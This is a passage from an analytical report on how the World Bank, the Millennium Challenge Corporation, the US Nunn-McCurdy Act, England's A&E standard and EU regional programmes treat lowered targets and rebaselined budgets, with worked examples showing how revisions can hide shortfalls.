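| 70% | 3.6 | Moderately satisfactory (4) |
| 80% | 3.4 | Moderately unsatisfactory (3) |

The average rounds to 5 whenever w is below 25%, so a project that revises its targets before spending a quarter of its money gets the same rating as if it had been judged only against the revised targets. If it has spent between 25% and 75% by then, it loses one point. The failure against the original targets puts the rating in the unsatisfactory half of the scale only if the project spent more than 75% before the revision.

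This gives teams a reason to revise early, as the Bank intends. But it is a weak deterrent to late revision, because a project can spend 70% of its money, cut its targets and still finish as moderately satisfactory. The deterrent is stronger when the two ratings are further apart. With a gap of one point, the original rating makes no difference if the project cuts its targets before spending half its money. With a gap of two points, the limit is a quarter, and with three it is a sixth. The Nepal project had spent 15%, just under a sixth, so its original rating would have made no difference even with a three-point gap.

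The greater problem is that spending is a poor measure of how early a revision comes. Suppose two projects each plan to spend $100 million evenly over five years. Both lower their targets at the end of the third year and finish with identical results, which earn a 3 against the original targets and a 5 against the lowered ones. At the time of the revision, one project has spent $60 million, as planned, while the other has spent only $20 million because it had trouble hiring contractors.

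| Project | Share paid out before the revision | Average | Final rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| On schedule | 60% | 3.8 | Moderately satisfactory (4) |
| Behind schedule | 20% | 4.6 | Satisfactory (5) |
| Behind schedule, and the Bank then cancels $50 million | 40% | 4.2 | Moderately satisfactory (4) |
| Behind schedule, and the Bank then adds $100 million | 10% | 4.8 | Satisfactory (5) |

The project that fell behind gets the better rating. Its slow spending was a symptom of the problems that led to the lower targets, but it also reduced the weight given to the original targets, which the project missed. Spending can also lag behind the schedule in real projects. The Nairobi project revised its targets ten weeks before it was due to close, when the Bank had paid out only about a third of the money.

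Probably few teams hold back spending to improve their ratings. The Independent Evaluation Group's *WBG Scorecard Formative Evaluation* cites earlier findings that the Bank's management tends to reward new lending and rapid disbursement, so a team that delayed on purpose would risk annoying its managers. But the formula still favours slow projects, even if nobody intends it to.

Changes in funding also distort the rating. If a struggling project gives back money that it can't use, the amount already spent becomes a larger share of the total, so the original targets count for more. In the example above, giving back $50 million lowers the project's rating by a point. If a project attracts more money, the original targets count for less, which helps its rating.

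The Liberia project shows how large that benefit can be. The Early Warning System's *Liberia Health Systems Strengthening*, an entry in a public database of development projects, lists the project's original cost as $15.15 million. The Bank eventually paid out $30.6 million. If total spending had stopped at $15.15 million, with the same three ratings and the same amounts spent before April 2019, the original objectives would have carried about 45% of the weight, giving an average of 4.2 and a final rating of moderately satisfactory. New money can therefore raise a rating simply by reducing the weight of the original objectives. This calculation doesn't predict what the project would have achieved with less money, and the two totals may not include exactly the same funds.

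The formula also does not account for why a project lowered its targets. The Bank wants to discourage cuts that follow poor results while allowing for those that follow a change in circumstances. But a project interrupted by an earthquake and one neglected by its managers will get the same weights if they have spent the same share of their money. A reviewer can consider the reason when deciding whether to split the rating, but it does not affect the calculation afterwards.

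### The case for weighting by money

The best defence of the Bank's weights is that a revision can only affect money that hasn't been spent. A team that has spent 10% of its budget can redirect the other 90% towards a better plan, so it makes sense to judge the project mainly on that plan. Once a team has spent 90%, it has little left to redirect, and a new target mostly changes how the results look. On this view, the slow project in the example deserves its higher rating. Its team still had $80 million to put to better use, and a heavy penalty for restructuring might have encouraged them to carry on with a plan that wasn't working.

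Weighting by disbursement is also practical, because every project has disbursement records and nobody needs to interpret them. If reviewers had to set the weights according to how much a team was to blame, they would need evidence that is often missing from a completion report, and the project's managers would have good reason to dispute every decision. With about 300 reviews a year, a crude rule may be fairer than a subtle one because reviewers can all apply it in the same way.

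A badly managed delay can also count against the Bank in the separate rating of its own performance. This safeguard is only partial, because if one of the Bank's grades for preparing and supervising the project is satisfactory and the other is unsatisfactory, the project's outcome rating determines the Bank's overall performance rating. A generous outcome rating can therefore raise the Bank's performance rating too.

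The weights could be based on time instead of money. If they followed the original schedule, both projects in the example would have reached 60% when they cut their targets, and both would end with a 4. But this would be unfair to a project that had to stop for reasons beyond its control. The Bank approved the Liberian project in May 2013. The World Bank's *Liberia Health Systems Strengthening Project*, the paper for the additional financing, gives the closing date at that point as May 2018. By January 2017 nearly three-quarters of that period had passed, some of it lost to an epidemic. Using the final schedule instead would bring back the old problem, because every extension would reduce the weight of the original targets.

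The case for disbursement weights is therefore fairly strong if the aim is to judge how well a project used the money it had left, but much weaker if the aim is to hold the project to its original promise. Under the Bank's manual, reviewers should not infer a single objective's weight from the resources allocated to it, yet the split rating comes close to doing this for a whole set of objectives. In Liberia, the project achieved almost nothing on its promise to improve infectious disease services, and the set of objectives that included this promise counted for 22.2% of the final rating. That figure reflects how much the Bank had paid out by January 2017, and it would have been lower if the project had started more slowly.

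## What rules do other funders and auditors apply?

The World Bank's split rating averages the grades for the original and revised targets. The Millennium Challenge Corporation, an American aid agency, instead judges projects on the revised target but limits the reasons for revising it. American law requires cost overruns on weapons programmes to be measured from both the original estimate and the current one. England's health service has kept its full standard for emergency care but set hospitals a lower target to reach first.

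### Replacing the target, with restrictions

The Millennium Challenge Corporation's monitoring and evaluation policy calls for assessing whether each project achieved its objective "in the timeframe and magnitude expected, as documented in the current M&E Plan". Because the policy refers to the "current" plan, a project is accountable for the revised target if the agency and the partner country have revised the plan.

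Managers can't get around this rule by revising the plan as they like, because many of the targets come from the cost-benefit analysis that the agency uses to decide whether to fund a project. According to Goldsmith and Pizer's *Program Monitoring*, the agency takes its baselines and targets directly from the costs and benefits in that analysis. Suppose a $10 million project is expected to bring 100,000 people benefits worth $120 each, or $12 million in total. If its managers ask for a target of 60,000 people, the expected benefits fall to $7.2 million, less than the cost. Anyone approving the lower target would then have to ask whether the project was still worth funding.

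A target that comes from the cost-benefit analysis can change only when the analysis does. The agency can update the analysis freely until 90 days after the agreement with the partner country takes effect. After that, it can update it only as part of an official programme change approved by a vice president, the chief executive or the board.

The rules are looser for other output and outcome targets. The agency accepts an official change to the programme, a new baseline, a correction of wrong data, or "exogenous factors" (events outside the programme) as a reason to change a target. It also lets a team move the date of an outcome target to preserve the exposure period, the time people need to spend with a project before results can appear. If better teaching takes three years to raise test scores and the teachers' training starts a year late, the team can test the pupils a year later. The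 later test is a fair way to find out whether the training works, although the pupils still got better teaching a year late.

Slow progress isn't on the Millennium Challenge Corporation's list of accepted reasons for changing targets. The Liberian health project's 2019 cuts, which the World Bank accepted on the basis of "progress to date", would have needed another justification there. But the Corporation is more lenient once the right official has approved a change, because it then judges the project only against the new targets. The World Bank keeps the original targets in the average even when lost funding explains the whole cut.

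The agency does keep a record of the old targets. A revised target needs the same approvals as the first plan, and an annex to the plan must list every target change since the agreement was signed, with the reason. Managers cannot put a new target into their quarterly progress table until it is in the plan. A careful reader can therefore find the original target and make the comparison, but someone who sees only the progress table may not know that the target changed.

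The policy also says that targets should ideally exist before the work starts, but it allows a plan to leave a target "to be determined" and fill it in later. If a team sets the target halfway through, when it already has results, the target is close to a forecast and there is no original to check it against. USAID's *Performance Indicator Targets* (2021), guidance from what was then the main American aid agency, was stricter and required teams to set a target for every indicator of an activity before they reported any actual data.

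Even an unchanged target is hard to apply when the evaluation takes place years after the target date. The Millennium Challenge Corporation reports a case in which evaluators collected data in 2020 but had targets only for 2015, the year the programme ended. A project that reached its 2015 target in 2020 may have needed the extra five years, and one that fell short in 2020 may have reached the target in 2015 and then declined. The agency concluded that plans should include targets for the years after a programme ends, when many evaluations take place.

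Checking results more strictly doesn't solve this problem. The Millennium Challenge Corporation has an independent evaluator assess every project, and the Inter-American Development Bank's *Project Evaluation at IDB and IDB Invest* (2025) claims stricter verification than other multilateral development banks use. A strict check could establish whether 49,000 people in Nairobi have better toilets, but not whether to compare that number with the original target or the lowered one.

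### A missed target in Mongolia

A fall in a target can also make it impossible to tell whether a project worked. The Millennium Challenge Corporation (MCC)'s Property Rights Project in Mongolia was meant to register *hashaa*, the fenced plots on which many urban families live. Evaluators planned a Special Hashaa Plot Survey to measure the project's effects, but according to MCC, the evaluation was cancelled because the project registered too few plots. Many residents had registered their own plots before the project's systematic registration began, as had residents of the control areas, which the evaluators needed for comparison.

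Both developments weakened the evaluation. A smaller sample can detect only larger effects, because precision depends on the square root of the sample size. If a survey of 4,000 plots could detect a rise in land values as small as 5%, a survey of 1,000 plots could detect only a rise of about 10% or more.

Registration in the control areas does further damage. Suppose 90% of the plots in the project areas end up registered and none in the control areas. The average difference between the areas is then 90% of the effect of registering a plot. If 60% of the control plots are registered too, the difference is only 30% of that effect. It is a third as large, so the evaluators would need about nine times as many plots to detect it. (These figures are invented, as are those for the survey.)

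The residents may have been no worse off, since they had registered their plots anyway. In that case the shortfall showed that the project was less necessary than its planners thought. But the cancelled evaluation might also have shown whether registration itself was worth paying for, which would have mattered to the next funder.

The agency advises telling the evaluator about a significant cut in an output target as soon as possible. Early notice may allow the evaluator to add plots, choose other control areas or study a different question. By the end, the evaluator can do little except explain why the evaluation could not answer its question.

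### Measuring from both baselines

Raising a project's approved budget makes it easier to call the project a success on cost. The US Congress passed the Nunn-McCurdy Act in 1982, after large overruns on the Black Hawk helicopter and the Patriot missile. The act requires the Department of Defense to report when a major weapons programme becomes much more expensive, and it addresses the problem of raised budgets by measuring the increase from two budgets at once.

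The Congressional Research Service's *The Nunn-McCurdy Act* describes the two measures of cost. The programme acquisition unit cost is the total cost of development, procurement and construction, divided by the number of units. The procurement unit cost includes only procurement spending. The department compares each with a current baseline, which is the latest approved estimate, and an original baseline, which normally dates from before full-scale engineering development. An increase over either baseline is enough to cause a breach, which can be significant or critical.

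| Increase in unit cost | Significant breach | Critical breach |
|---|---|---|
| Over the current baseline | 15% or more | 25% or more |
| Over the original baseline | 30% or more | 50% or more |

Congress added the original baseline in the defence act for the 2006 financial year because the department could otherwise avoid a breach by resetting the current baseline. Suppose a weapon was meant to cost $100 million per unit. Its cost rises by 14.5% three times, and each time the department adopts the new cost as its current baseline.

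| | Unit cost | Over the current baseline | Over the original baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| First rise | $114.5 million | 14.5% | 14.5% |
| Second rise | $131.1 million | 14.5% | 31.1% |
| Third rise | $150.1 million | 14.5% | 50.1% |

This programme's cost has gone up by half, yet it never has a breach if each rise is measured only from the current baseline. If the rises are measured from the original baseline, the programme has a significant breach at the second rise and a critical one at the third. The Congressional Research Service reports that the change in the law immediately moved 11 programmes from having no breach into the significant category.

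The department can revise even the original baseline after a critical breach. Congress also made an exception for programmes that were already more than 50% over when the new rule began, and according to the U.S. Code, their current baseline was treated as the original one. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Resetting the Baseline* names two of them, the F-22A fighter and the Global Hawk drone, whose overruns of more than 50% therefore did not count as breaches. But the law required later reports on such programmes to show the first estimate, unadjusted, alongside the one that had replaced it. This is perhaps the best part of the arrangement, because Congress could still see the old baseline after the department got a usable new one.

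After a significant breach, the department only has to report to Congress. After a critical one, it has to find the root cause, and since 2009 the law has presumed that the programme will end unless the Secretary of Defense certifies that it is essential to national security, that the new cost estimate is reasonable, that it matters more than the programmes that will lose money to it, and that its management can control further increases. A certified programme must then be restructured and approved again.

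The best-known recent case is the Sentinel, a nuclear missile due to replace the Minuteman III. In January 2024 the Air Force reported that its unit cost had risen from about $118 million to about $162 million. This 37% increase was enough for a critical breach against the current baseline but not against the original. By July the department put the cost of a modified programme at about $141 billion, 81% more than its 2020 estimate, and certified that the programme should continue. A new baseline makes sense for managing the remaining work, because managers can't control next year's spending by comparing it with a budget that has been unrealistic for years. But if Sentinel later finishes 5% above a new baseline, it will be very misleading to describe the whole programme as "5% over budget".

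Nunn-McCurdy breaches fell from an average of about 5.7 a year over the 13 years beginning in 1997 to 2.4 a year over the ten years beginning in 2012, according to the Congressional Research Service's *DOD Cost Overruns and The Nunn-McCurdy Act* (2025). The law may not be the cause. The agency's earlier report lists other possible causes, including tighter budgets, better estimates and fewer new programmes, and notes that few analysts attribute the slower growth in costs to the act. Only two programmes were cancelled after a critical breach between the 2009 reform and 2016.

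The law also works poorly when quantities change. The department planned to buy 24,000 Small Diameter Bombs but cut the order to 12,600 after reviewing how many it needed. The price of each bomb fell from $24,000 to $23,000, but the programme acquisition unit cost rose by 17%, a significant breach, because the department had to spread the fixed costs over fewer bombs. The published figures imply fixed costs of roughly $166 million, or about $6,900 per bomb for the larger order and $13,200 for the smaller one.

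A smaller order can also help a programme avoid a breach. According to a media report cited by the Congressional Research Service, the manager of the AH-1Z attack helicopter programme said the programme had cut a planned purchase from 105 helicopters to 58 to avoid one. If the account is right, the programme avoided reporting a cost problem by buying fewer helicopters. Cutting an order usually raises the unit cost, as it did for the bombs, so this would work only if the cancelled helicopters cost more than the average.

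In the defence act for the 2012 financial year, Congress relaxed the penalty for programmes whose unit cost rises mainly because the size of the order changed. A programme with a critical breach can keep its existing approval if, without the change in quantity, its unit cost would have risen by no more than 5% over the current baseline or 10% over the original. The department must also show that it didn't change the order because of rising costs, delays or technical problems. This test is more demanding than asking a manager for a reason, because it measures how much of the increase the reason can explain.

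### Which baseline is the right one?

In 2008 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, estimated that agencies had rebaselined 48% of their major information technology projects. Of those, about half had been rebaselined at least twice and about 11% at least four times. The reasons included changes in a project's goals and funding, so a rebaselined project was not necessarily hiding an overrun. But Congress could learn very little from a report that a project was "on budget" unless it knew which budget was meant. The study is now 18 years old and can't show how often agencies rebaseline projects today.

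The obvious remedy is to hold programmes to their original estimates, but those estimates can be bad from the start. POGO's *Amend Nunn-McCurdy Act to Improve Defense Acquisition Oversight*, a fact sheet from an American watchdog group, argues that Congress must ensure that weapons programmes do not exceed their original cost estimates. The Congressional Research Service, however, cites a 2006 presentation by Gary Payton, an Air Force official, in which an understated cost leads to a low budget, companies bid even lower, and the real cost emerges five to ten years later. A manager who joins such a programme in its fourth year may run it well and still report a huge overrun.

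Researchers who study large construction projects disagree about which estimate to measure cost overruns from. Bent Flyvbjerg and his colleagues use the estimate that officials had when they decided to build. Their 2002 study of 258 transport projects found that actual costs were on average 28% higher than estimated. Peter Love and Dominic Ahiaga-Dagbui have challenged this work, arguing that the estimate at the decision to build often describes an early version of the project and that the price at contract award is a better starting point.

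The best argument for measuring from the early estimate is that the decision used that figure. If a government chose a railway over a bus network because the railway would cost $500 million, a later and more accurate price cannot show whether that choice was well informed. Measuring from the contract price leaves out every increase between the decision and the contract award, which may be most of them. It also gives planners a reason to keep the first figure low, because nobody will compare the final cost with it.

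Love and Ahiaga-Dagbui's best argument is that estimated and final costs should be compared for the same project. Between the decision and the contract, a government may add stations, move a line underground or respond to residents' objections. The final cost is then for a different railway from the one in the estimate. Calling the whole difference an overrun blames the estimators for changes that somebody requested and was perhaps willing to pay for.

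Suppose officials approve a railway at $500 million. They then add two stations that cost $120 million, award the contract at $700 million and finish at $770 million. The overrun is 54% measured against the approved estimate and 10% measured against the contract price. Adding the stations to the approved estimate raises it to $620 million and reduces the overrun to 24%.

The 24% seems the fairest measure of the original estimate, because it keeps the early date and allows for the larger railway. But it depends on a reliable price for the stations, and planners who want to excuse an overrun have a reason to exaggerate that price. The 10% is useful for judging whoever managed the construction contract, but it leaves out the $80 million increase that came before the contract and was unrelated to the stations. Flyvbjerg's starting point is therefore better for judging a public decision, as long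 as the evaluator prices the changes in scope separately. If nobody recorded those changes, the evaluator should give both percentages and say that the cause of the difference is unknown.

### Keeping the standard and adding an interim target

Another approach is to keep the target and set a lower objective alongside it, as England has done for accident and emergency (A&E) departments. Since 2010 the standard has been that at least 95% of patients should be admitted, transferred or discharged within four hours. According to the Nuffield Trust's *A&E waiting times* (2026), the health service's planning framework for 2026/27 to 2028/29 sets an objective of 82%, while the four-hour pledge remains in the handbook to the NHS Constitution, which sets out patients' rights.

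The service is well short of either figure. *Managing the flow of patients through hospital from A&E* (2026), by the National Audit Office, Parliament's spending auditor, puts the result for 2025-26 at 74.9%, with about 28 million attendances. It compares that result with the 95% target. Healthcare Today's *Few improvements in A&E* (2026) adds that the service last met that target in 2013-14.

| | Within four hours | Longer waits, per 28 million attendances |
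|---|---|---|
| Full standard | 95% | 1.4 million |
| Planning objective | 82% | 5.0 million |
| Result, 2025-26 | 74.9% | 7.0 million |

The case for the interim figure is that 95% is too far away to guide a hospital's work this year. A manager whose hospital is at 75% and has to reach 95% by next spring will fail whatever she does, and may give up or manipulate the figures, as some English hospitals did under the earlier star ratings. Reaching 82% is hard but perhaps possible. It would cover about a third of the distance to the full standard and cut the wait to less than four hours for two million people a year.

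People may begin to treat the interim figure as the standard. At 82%, about 3.6 million more patients a year would wait over four hours than the full standard allows. Hospitals that reached their objective would deserve credit for improving, but those patients would still not have received what the handbook promises.

Official announcements can make the distance harder to see even without changing a target. NHS England's *Busiest summer ever for NHS but A&Es see record numbers* (2026) puts a record number of patients seen within four hours in its headline. A record number is easier to achieve when more people arrive, and annual attendances have grown by 6.5 million since 2011-12, from about 21.5 million. If A&E departments had met the 95% standard exactly in 2011-12, they would have dealt with about 20.4 million patients within four hours, and 1.1 million would have waited longer. In 2025-26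 they dealt with about 21 million within four hours, while 7 million waited longer.

A later NHS England statement, *NHS elective performance at 5-year high amid record demand* (2026), has the same weakness. It reports that almost 66% of patients have waited less than 18 weeks for planned treatment, but describes the number seen within four hours in A&E only as "high".

Even the percentage can mislead, because it combines very different departments. NHS Providers (2025), which represents hospital trusts, gave a national figure of 74% for October 2025. The Royal College of Emergency Medicine's *‘It’s a political failure’* (2025) gave 60.1% for major departments in the same month. Together with the attendance figures, these percentages imply that the remaining sites, such as minor injury units, dealt with roughly 96% of their patients in time. If five in every hundred patients went to a minor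 unit instead of a major department, and nothing else changed, the national figure would rise by almost two percentage points. Those patients might benefit, but the major departments would be no faster for the people who still needed them.

The set of hospitals included in the percentage has also changed. Fourteen trusts tested alternative measures between May 2019 and June 2023, and NHS England's *Statistical commentary July 2026* (2026) notes that the four-hour figures for that period exclude them. A comparison between 2022 and 2026 therefore covers two different sets of hospitals, much as a cost comparison for a rebaselined rail project can cover two different railways.

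The latest monthly figure for the four-hour measure in NHS Providers' *NHS Activity Tracker* (2026) is 77.1%, for March 2026, up from 74% in October 2025. Part of the improvement may be seasonal, and the measure does not distinguish a wait of five hours from one of fifteen. That October, one in nine patients at major departments waited 12 hours or more. Healthcare Today cites an official analysis in which patients who waited that long were twice as likely to die within 30 days of leaving A&E as those who waited two hours. The analysis doesn't prove that waiting caused the deaths, since sicker patients may wait longer for a bed, but it is a good reason to look at the longest waits too.

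The auditor and the doctors' college both still use the 95% standard, which protects it better than the handbook can on its own. If official reports and auditors began to compare results only with the interim target of 82%, that target would replace the standard in practice without anyone formally lowering it.

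## How often are targets lowered, and do the revisions hide shortfalls?

In the European Union's regional development programmes, managers changed about two-thirds of their targets at least once, and they lowered somewhat more targets than they raised. Finding out how many of the cuts hid a shortfall is harder, because it requires comparing the final results with the original targets, and researchers who count revisions tend not to do that.

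### Two-thirds of targets revised

The largest count is in *Measuring achievements* (Molica, Santos and Conte, 2024), which covers 202 programmes of the European Regional Development Fund. The fund pays for projects such as business grants, broadband networks and energy saving in homes. The programmes belonged to the EU's 2014-2020 budget but could spend money until the end of 2023, the year of their final targets. National or regional authorities ran them, and the European Commission had to approve all targets and any changes to them.

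The Commission publishes each programme's indicators and targets year by year. Molica and colleagues compared each target with the previous year's, from 2015 to 2022. They included only output indicators, such as the number of firms receiving grants, and left out those created for the Covid-19 pandemic. This left 9,669 indicators that appeared in at least two consecutive years.

| What happened to the target | Share of indicators |
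|---|---|
| Never changed | 34.2% |
| Only lowered | 29.1% |
| Only raised | 23.8% |
| Lowered at one time and raised at another | 12.9% |

Authorities lowered 42% of the targets at some point and raised 37%. They revised more than a quarter of the targets at least twice.

The changes were also large, with a median cut of 39.2% and a median increase of 58.4%. The typical cut was slightly larger in proportion than the typical increase, because a 58.4% increase would not fully reverse it. A target of 1,000 firms cut by 39.2% falls to 608, and would then have to rise by 64.5% to return to 1,000.

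A cut of this size can easily change whether a programme is judged a success. If a programme promised grants to 1,000 firms and reached 650, it missed its original target by 35%. If that target had been lowered by the median amount, the programme would have exceeded it by 7%.

An authority can also drop an indicator altogether, which a count of lowered targets leaves out. Authorities removed 1,268 indicators between 2017 and 2022, about one in eight of all they had used, and added 1,129 new ones. Molica and colleagues take this as a sign that the programmes' overall objectives were fairly stable, although they call the turnover "non-negligible". A shortfall is harder to detect when an indicator is dropped than when its target is lowered, because there may be no final result to compare with the original target.

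The regional figures give little support to the idea that weak administration explains why so many targets are revised. Authorities revised 64.4% of targets in the EU's less developed regions and 67.4% in its more developed ones. An authority without good data or experienced staff will probably set poor targets, so if capacity were the main problem, the less developed regions would probably have the higher rate, although a region's wealth is only a rough guide to the quality of its administration. Revision rates vary much more between countries, from 10% in Luxembourg to 91.4% in Denmark.

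The type of work seems to matter more. Authorities revised 74% of targets for research and innovation and 73% for small and medium-sized businesses, but only 47% for network infrastructure. This makes sense, because it is easier to predict the length of a planned railway than the number of firms that will apply for a grant. Molica and colleagues' own figures for climate change (54.5%) and network infrastructure (47.1%) are both well below the average, yet they conclude that climate and infrastructure are among the areas most prone to change.

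Similarly, authorities revised the targets of 73% of "common" indicators, which the Commission defines for everyone, but only 56% of those they had designed themselves. Perhaps they understood their own indicators better, but they may also have chosen indicators on which they were sure to do well. A low revision rate therefore does not prove that targets were good, since easy targets do not need lowering. Molica and colleagues also note that cautious authorities may set low targets to avoid criticism.

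### The peaks in 2018 and 2020

The revisions came mostly in two years.

| Year | Targets changed | Lowered | Raised |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 1.2% | 0.8% | 0.4% |
| 2017 | 6.5% | 3.1% | 3.4% |
| 2018 | 27.0% | 15.4% | 11.6% |
| 2019 | 7.4% | 4.2% | 3.3% |
| 2020 | 50.6% | 28.0% | 22.7% |
| 2021 | 18.9% | 9.4% | 9.5% |
| 2022 | 6.1% | 3.1% | 3.0% |

The first peak looks suspicious because authorities had a financial reason to make their targets easier that year. About 6% of each programme's money was in a "performance reserve", which the programme received only if it met certain interim targets by the end of 2018. Authorities also replaced far more indicators than usual that year, removing 505 and adding 502, compared with 109 and 232 the year before. Molica and colleagues think some authorities may have added indicators with interim targets that were easier to reach.

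However, the mix of cuts and increases hardly changed. Cuts made up 57% of the revisions in 2018, 56% in 2019 and 55% in 2020. If the reserve had led many authorities to switch to easier targets, the share of cuts should have been noticeably higher in 2018 than in later years. This evidence isn't decisive, because the table covers the final targets for 2023, while the first payment from the reserve depended on the interim ones. An authority could have lowered its interim target and left the final one unchanged.

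The 2018 peak could also have an innocent explanation. Most programmes only began work in earnest in 2016, so by 2018 their managers had two or three years of experience to compare with their first estimates. An honest review at that stage would produce many changes, both up and down, as happened here.

The second peak was largely due to the pandemic. Authorities moved money to deal with the emergency, so they lowered targets for work that lost funding and raised them for work that gained it. Because Molica and colleagues excluded pandemic indicators, their figures probably overstate the share of 2020 revisions that lowered targets. For example, if a region moved money from business grants to hospital equipment, the study would count the lower target for grants but not the new target for equipment.

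The Brexit referendum was another shock that affected targets. UK programmes, which are not in the main figures, changed 15.9% of their targets in 2017, the year after the referendum, compared with 6.5% in the 27 other countries.

Revisions tend to follow deadlines and shocks, but their timing doesn't show why authorities made them. To show that authorities lowered targets to hide shortfalls, researchers would at least have to find that programmes running behind cut their targets more often than programmes running to plan. Molica and colleagues did not test this. They call their study descriptive and say that someone should ask the authorities why they made the changes.

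All three researchers work for the Commission, which approved the revisions, although the paper states that their views are not an official position. They suggest many innocent reasons for changing targets, including crises, long budget periods and learning from experience, but they also ask, "What are we really measuring if we can constantly change our targets?" Their main finding is unflattering to the Commission, and the data are public.

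### When payment depends on the target

In 2021 the European Court of Auditors, the EU's external auditor, examined the performance reserve and, according to Molica and colleagues, found that programmes had changed about 55% of its targets or indicators between 2014 and 2018. The rules allowed changes only in "duly justified" cases, such as when a target rested on a wrong assumption. Either there were good reasons to change more than half of the targets or indicators, or the test was not very strict.

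This is well above the rate for final targets in general, which is at most 35% if the yearly figures for 2016 to 2018 are added up, and lower if authorities changed some targets twice. Including the indicators they dropped would add only about six or seven percentage points. The comparison is rough because the auditors and the researchers did not count exactly the same things, but it suggests that authorities are more likely to revise a target when money depends on it.

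Timing could also explain the difference. An authority that discovered a mistake in a 2018 target had to correct it by 2018, but it could correct a mistake in a 2023 target later. By 2022, authorities had also revised 66% of final targets. The reserve may therefore have brought forward revisions that they would have made anyway.

The EU has since gone much further in linking money to targets. Its Recovery and Resilience Facility, the main part of its pandemic recovery programme, pays governments for reaching agreed milestones and targets instead of repaying their costs. A government can change a target only if "objective circumstances" beyond its control have made it unachievable, and must give the Commission detailed evidence. Even so, Molica and colleagues reported in 2024 that many countries had revised their plans in the preceding months.

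A rule like this should stop a government from lowering a target merely because its own officials were slow. But a government that misses a target under the new system can lose the payment attached to it, whereas a regional authority that missed one in the older programmes mostly risked embarrassment and a small part of its money. Governments therefore have more reason to look for an objective circumstance, and the Commission may find it harder to refuse a doubtful one.

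Molica and colleagues suggest setting targets as a range, so that a moderate shock would not require a formal revision. This would probably reduce the number of revisions. But if a programme gets full credit for reaching the minimum, a wide range amounts to setting a lower target in advance.

### Revisions in the World Bank's portfolio

*Results and Performance of the World Bank Group 2023* (2023), by the Bank's Independent Evaluation Group, compares 273 Bank projects that closed between March 2020 and April 2022 with 398 that closed in roughly the two years before the pandemic.

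| | Closed before the pandemic | Closed during the pandemic |
|---|---|---|
| Restructurings per project | 1.9 | 2.6 |
| Projects that changed their closing date | 78% | 86% |
| Projects that revised their results framework | 61% | 70% |
| Projects with a split rating | 3% | 22% |

A results framework is a project's list of indicators and targets. Revising it may mean lowering a target, replacing a poor indicator, or adding an indicator for a new region. The 70% is therefore not the share of projects that lowered a target, which the report does not give.

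The split ratings are more informative. But reviewers also split the ratings of projects that expanded and had trouble in the new areas, so not all of the 22% had lowered their targets. The figure is best read as an upper limit on the share of projects in which reviewers found that a lower target improved the grade.

It is not clear why the share rose from 3% to 22%. Revisions to results frameworks became only slightly more common, and the pandemic took up only 14% of the average project's life. Teams may have cut targets more deeply when the pandemic struck near the end of their projects. Reviewers may also have become more willing to split ratings, in which case part of the increase reflects better detection.

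In the pandemic group, 15.4% of projects had low efficacy (modest or negligible). If every project with a split rating had low efficacy against its original targets, and none was already among the 15.4%, the share with low efficacy would rise to about 37%. (This calculation is not the Bank's.) The true figure is probably lower, because both assumptions are extreme. Lowered targets may therefore hide many shortfalls, but they could not have turned a mostly unsuccessful group of projects into a mostly successful one.

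That limit covers only changes that reviewers noticed and treated as formal revisions. It also applies to an unusually successful group of projects, because the evaluators included only those whose reviews were complete by December 2022, and projects with good results tend to finish their completion reports sooner. The evaluators warn that the ratings will probably fall as later reports come in.

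The Bank's ratings were already rising before the pandemic. The share of projects rated moderately satisfactory or better rose from 79% in the 2019 financial year to 88% in 2020, according to the Independent Evaluation Group's *Results and Performance of the World Bank Group 2021* (2021). To check whether its reviewers had become more lenient, the group looked at how often their ratings differed from those of the Bank's own staff. They differed for 18% of projects in 2019 and 15% in 2020, which the group considered a very small change.

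This check could not have detected easier targets, because staff and reviewers would agree that a project had met its target even if the target was undemanding. According to the same report, the Bank sometimes approves indicators and targets that "do not robustly measure development results". This doesn't show that easier targets caused the increase. The group also found that monitoring and project preparation had improved over the same period, and either could have improved the results or at least the evidence for them.

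#### Does revising early help?

The evaluators also argue that timely revisions help projects succeed. For projects with split ratings, they plotted the "shift" in efficacy (the final grade minus the grade based on the original targets) against the share of money spent before the revision. The shift tended to be larger when the revision came earlier.

At least part of this pattern comes from the formula for split ratings, which gives the revised targets more weight when a revision comes early. If w is again the share of money spent before the revision, and O and R are the grades against the original and revised targets, then

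shift = wO + (1 − w)R − O = (1 − w)(R − O)

Suppose that every revision, early or late, makes exactly one point of difference between the two grades.

| Money spent before the revision | Shift in the final grade |
|---|---|
| 10% | 0.9 points |
| 40% | 0.6 points |
| 80% | 0.2 points |

The early revisions appear to work much better, even though all the revisions are assumed to be equally effective. The chart would slope this way even if timing made no difference to anyone outside the Bank. Both grades are also based on the same final result, so a gap between them can show that the revised targets were easier to meet or fitted the project better, but not that the revision led to more clinics or better schools.

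The group's other evidence has a similar weakness. It examined 54 projects where reviewers had rated monitoring and evaluation as modest, and found that 93% had started with a flawed results framework, with problems such as unsuitable indicators or unrealistic targets. According to the group, revising these frameworks and collecting extra evidence helped projects to earn a "substantial" grade for efficacy. But the group did not separate the effect of better indicators, which may capture achievements that the old ones missed, from that of lower targets, which can produce the same grade without any new achievement. It acknowledges that more analysis is needed and that it did not assess whether the original targets were realistic.

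The Bank introduced the split rating in 2005, partly to encourage teams to restructure early. The Independent Evaluation Group's *Promote Adaptiveness* reports that the new rule did not make restructuring more frequent or more timely. It also finds little support for the common staff belief that restructuring necessarily lowers the outcome rating. This is not surprising, because the original targets often carry too little weight to affect the final rating.

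### Do projects improve after a restructuring?

*Neither Too Little, nor Too Late* (Martin, Leguia Alegria and Han, 2026) follows World Bank projects while they are still running to find out whether they do better after restructuring. It uses two ratings from the Bank's regular status reports, one for implementation progress (how well the work is going) and one for progress towards the project's development objectives.

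Teams often restructure a project because it is in trouble, so restructured projects may look worse than others even if restructuring helps. Comparing the same project before and after could overstate the benefit of restructuring, because a project that restructures at its lowest point may recover somewhat whatever its managers do.

The researchers dealt with this in two ways. The first was a regression with two-way fixed effects, which accounts for lasting differences between projects, such as a difficult location, and for events that affect all projects at once, such as a pandemic. The second was a matching method called PanelMatch, which matches each restructured project with similar projects that have not yet restructured and compares their ratings over time.

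As an invented example, suppose a project has a rating of 3 when it restructures, and the matching method pairs it with five similar projects that also have a 3. A year later, the restructured project has a 4 and the others average 3.3. The estimated effect of restructuring is 0.7 points, because the project would probably have gained 0.3 points anyway, as the others did. The method works well if the projects are alike, but it can go wrong if something unrecorded, such as the arrival of a more capable minister, leads to both the restructuring and the improvement.

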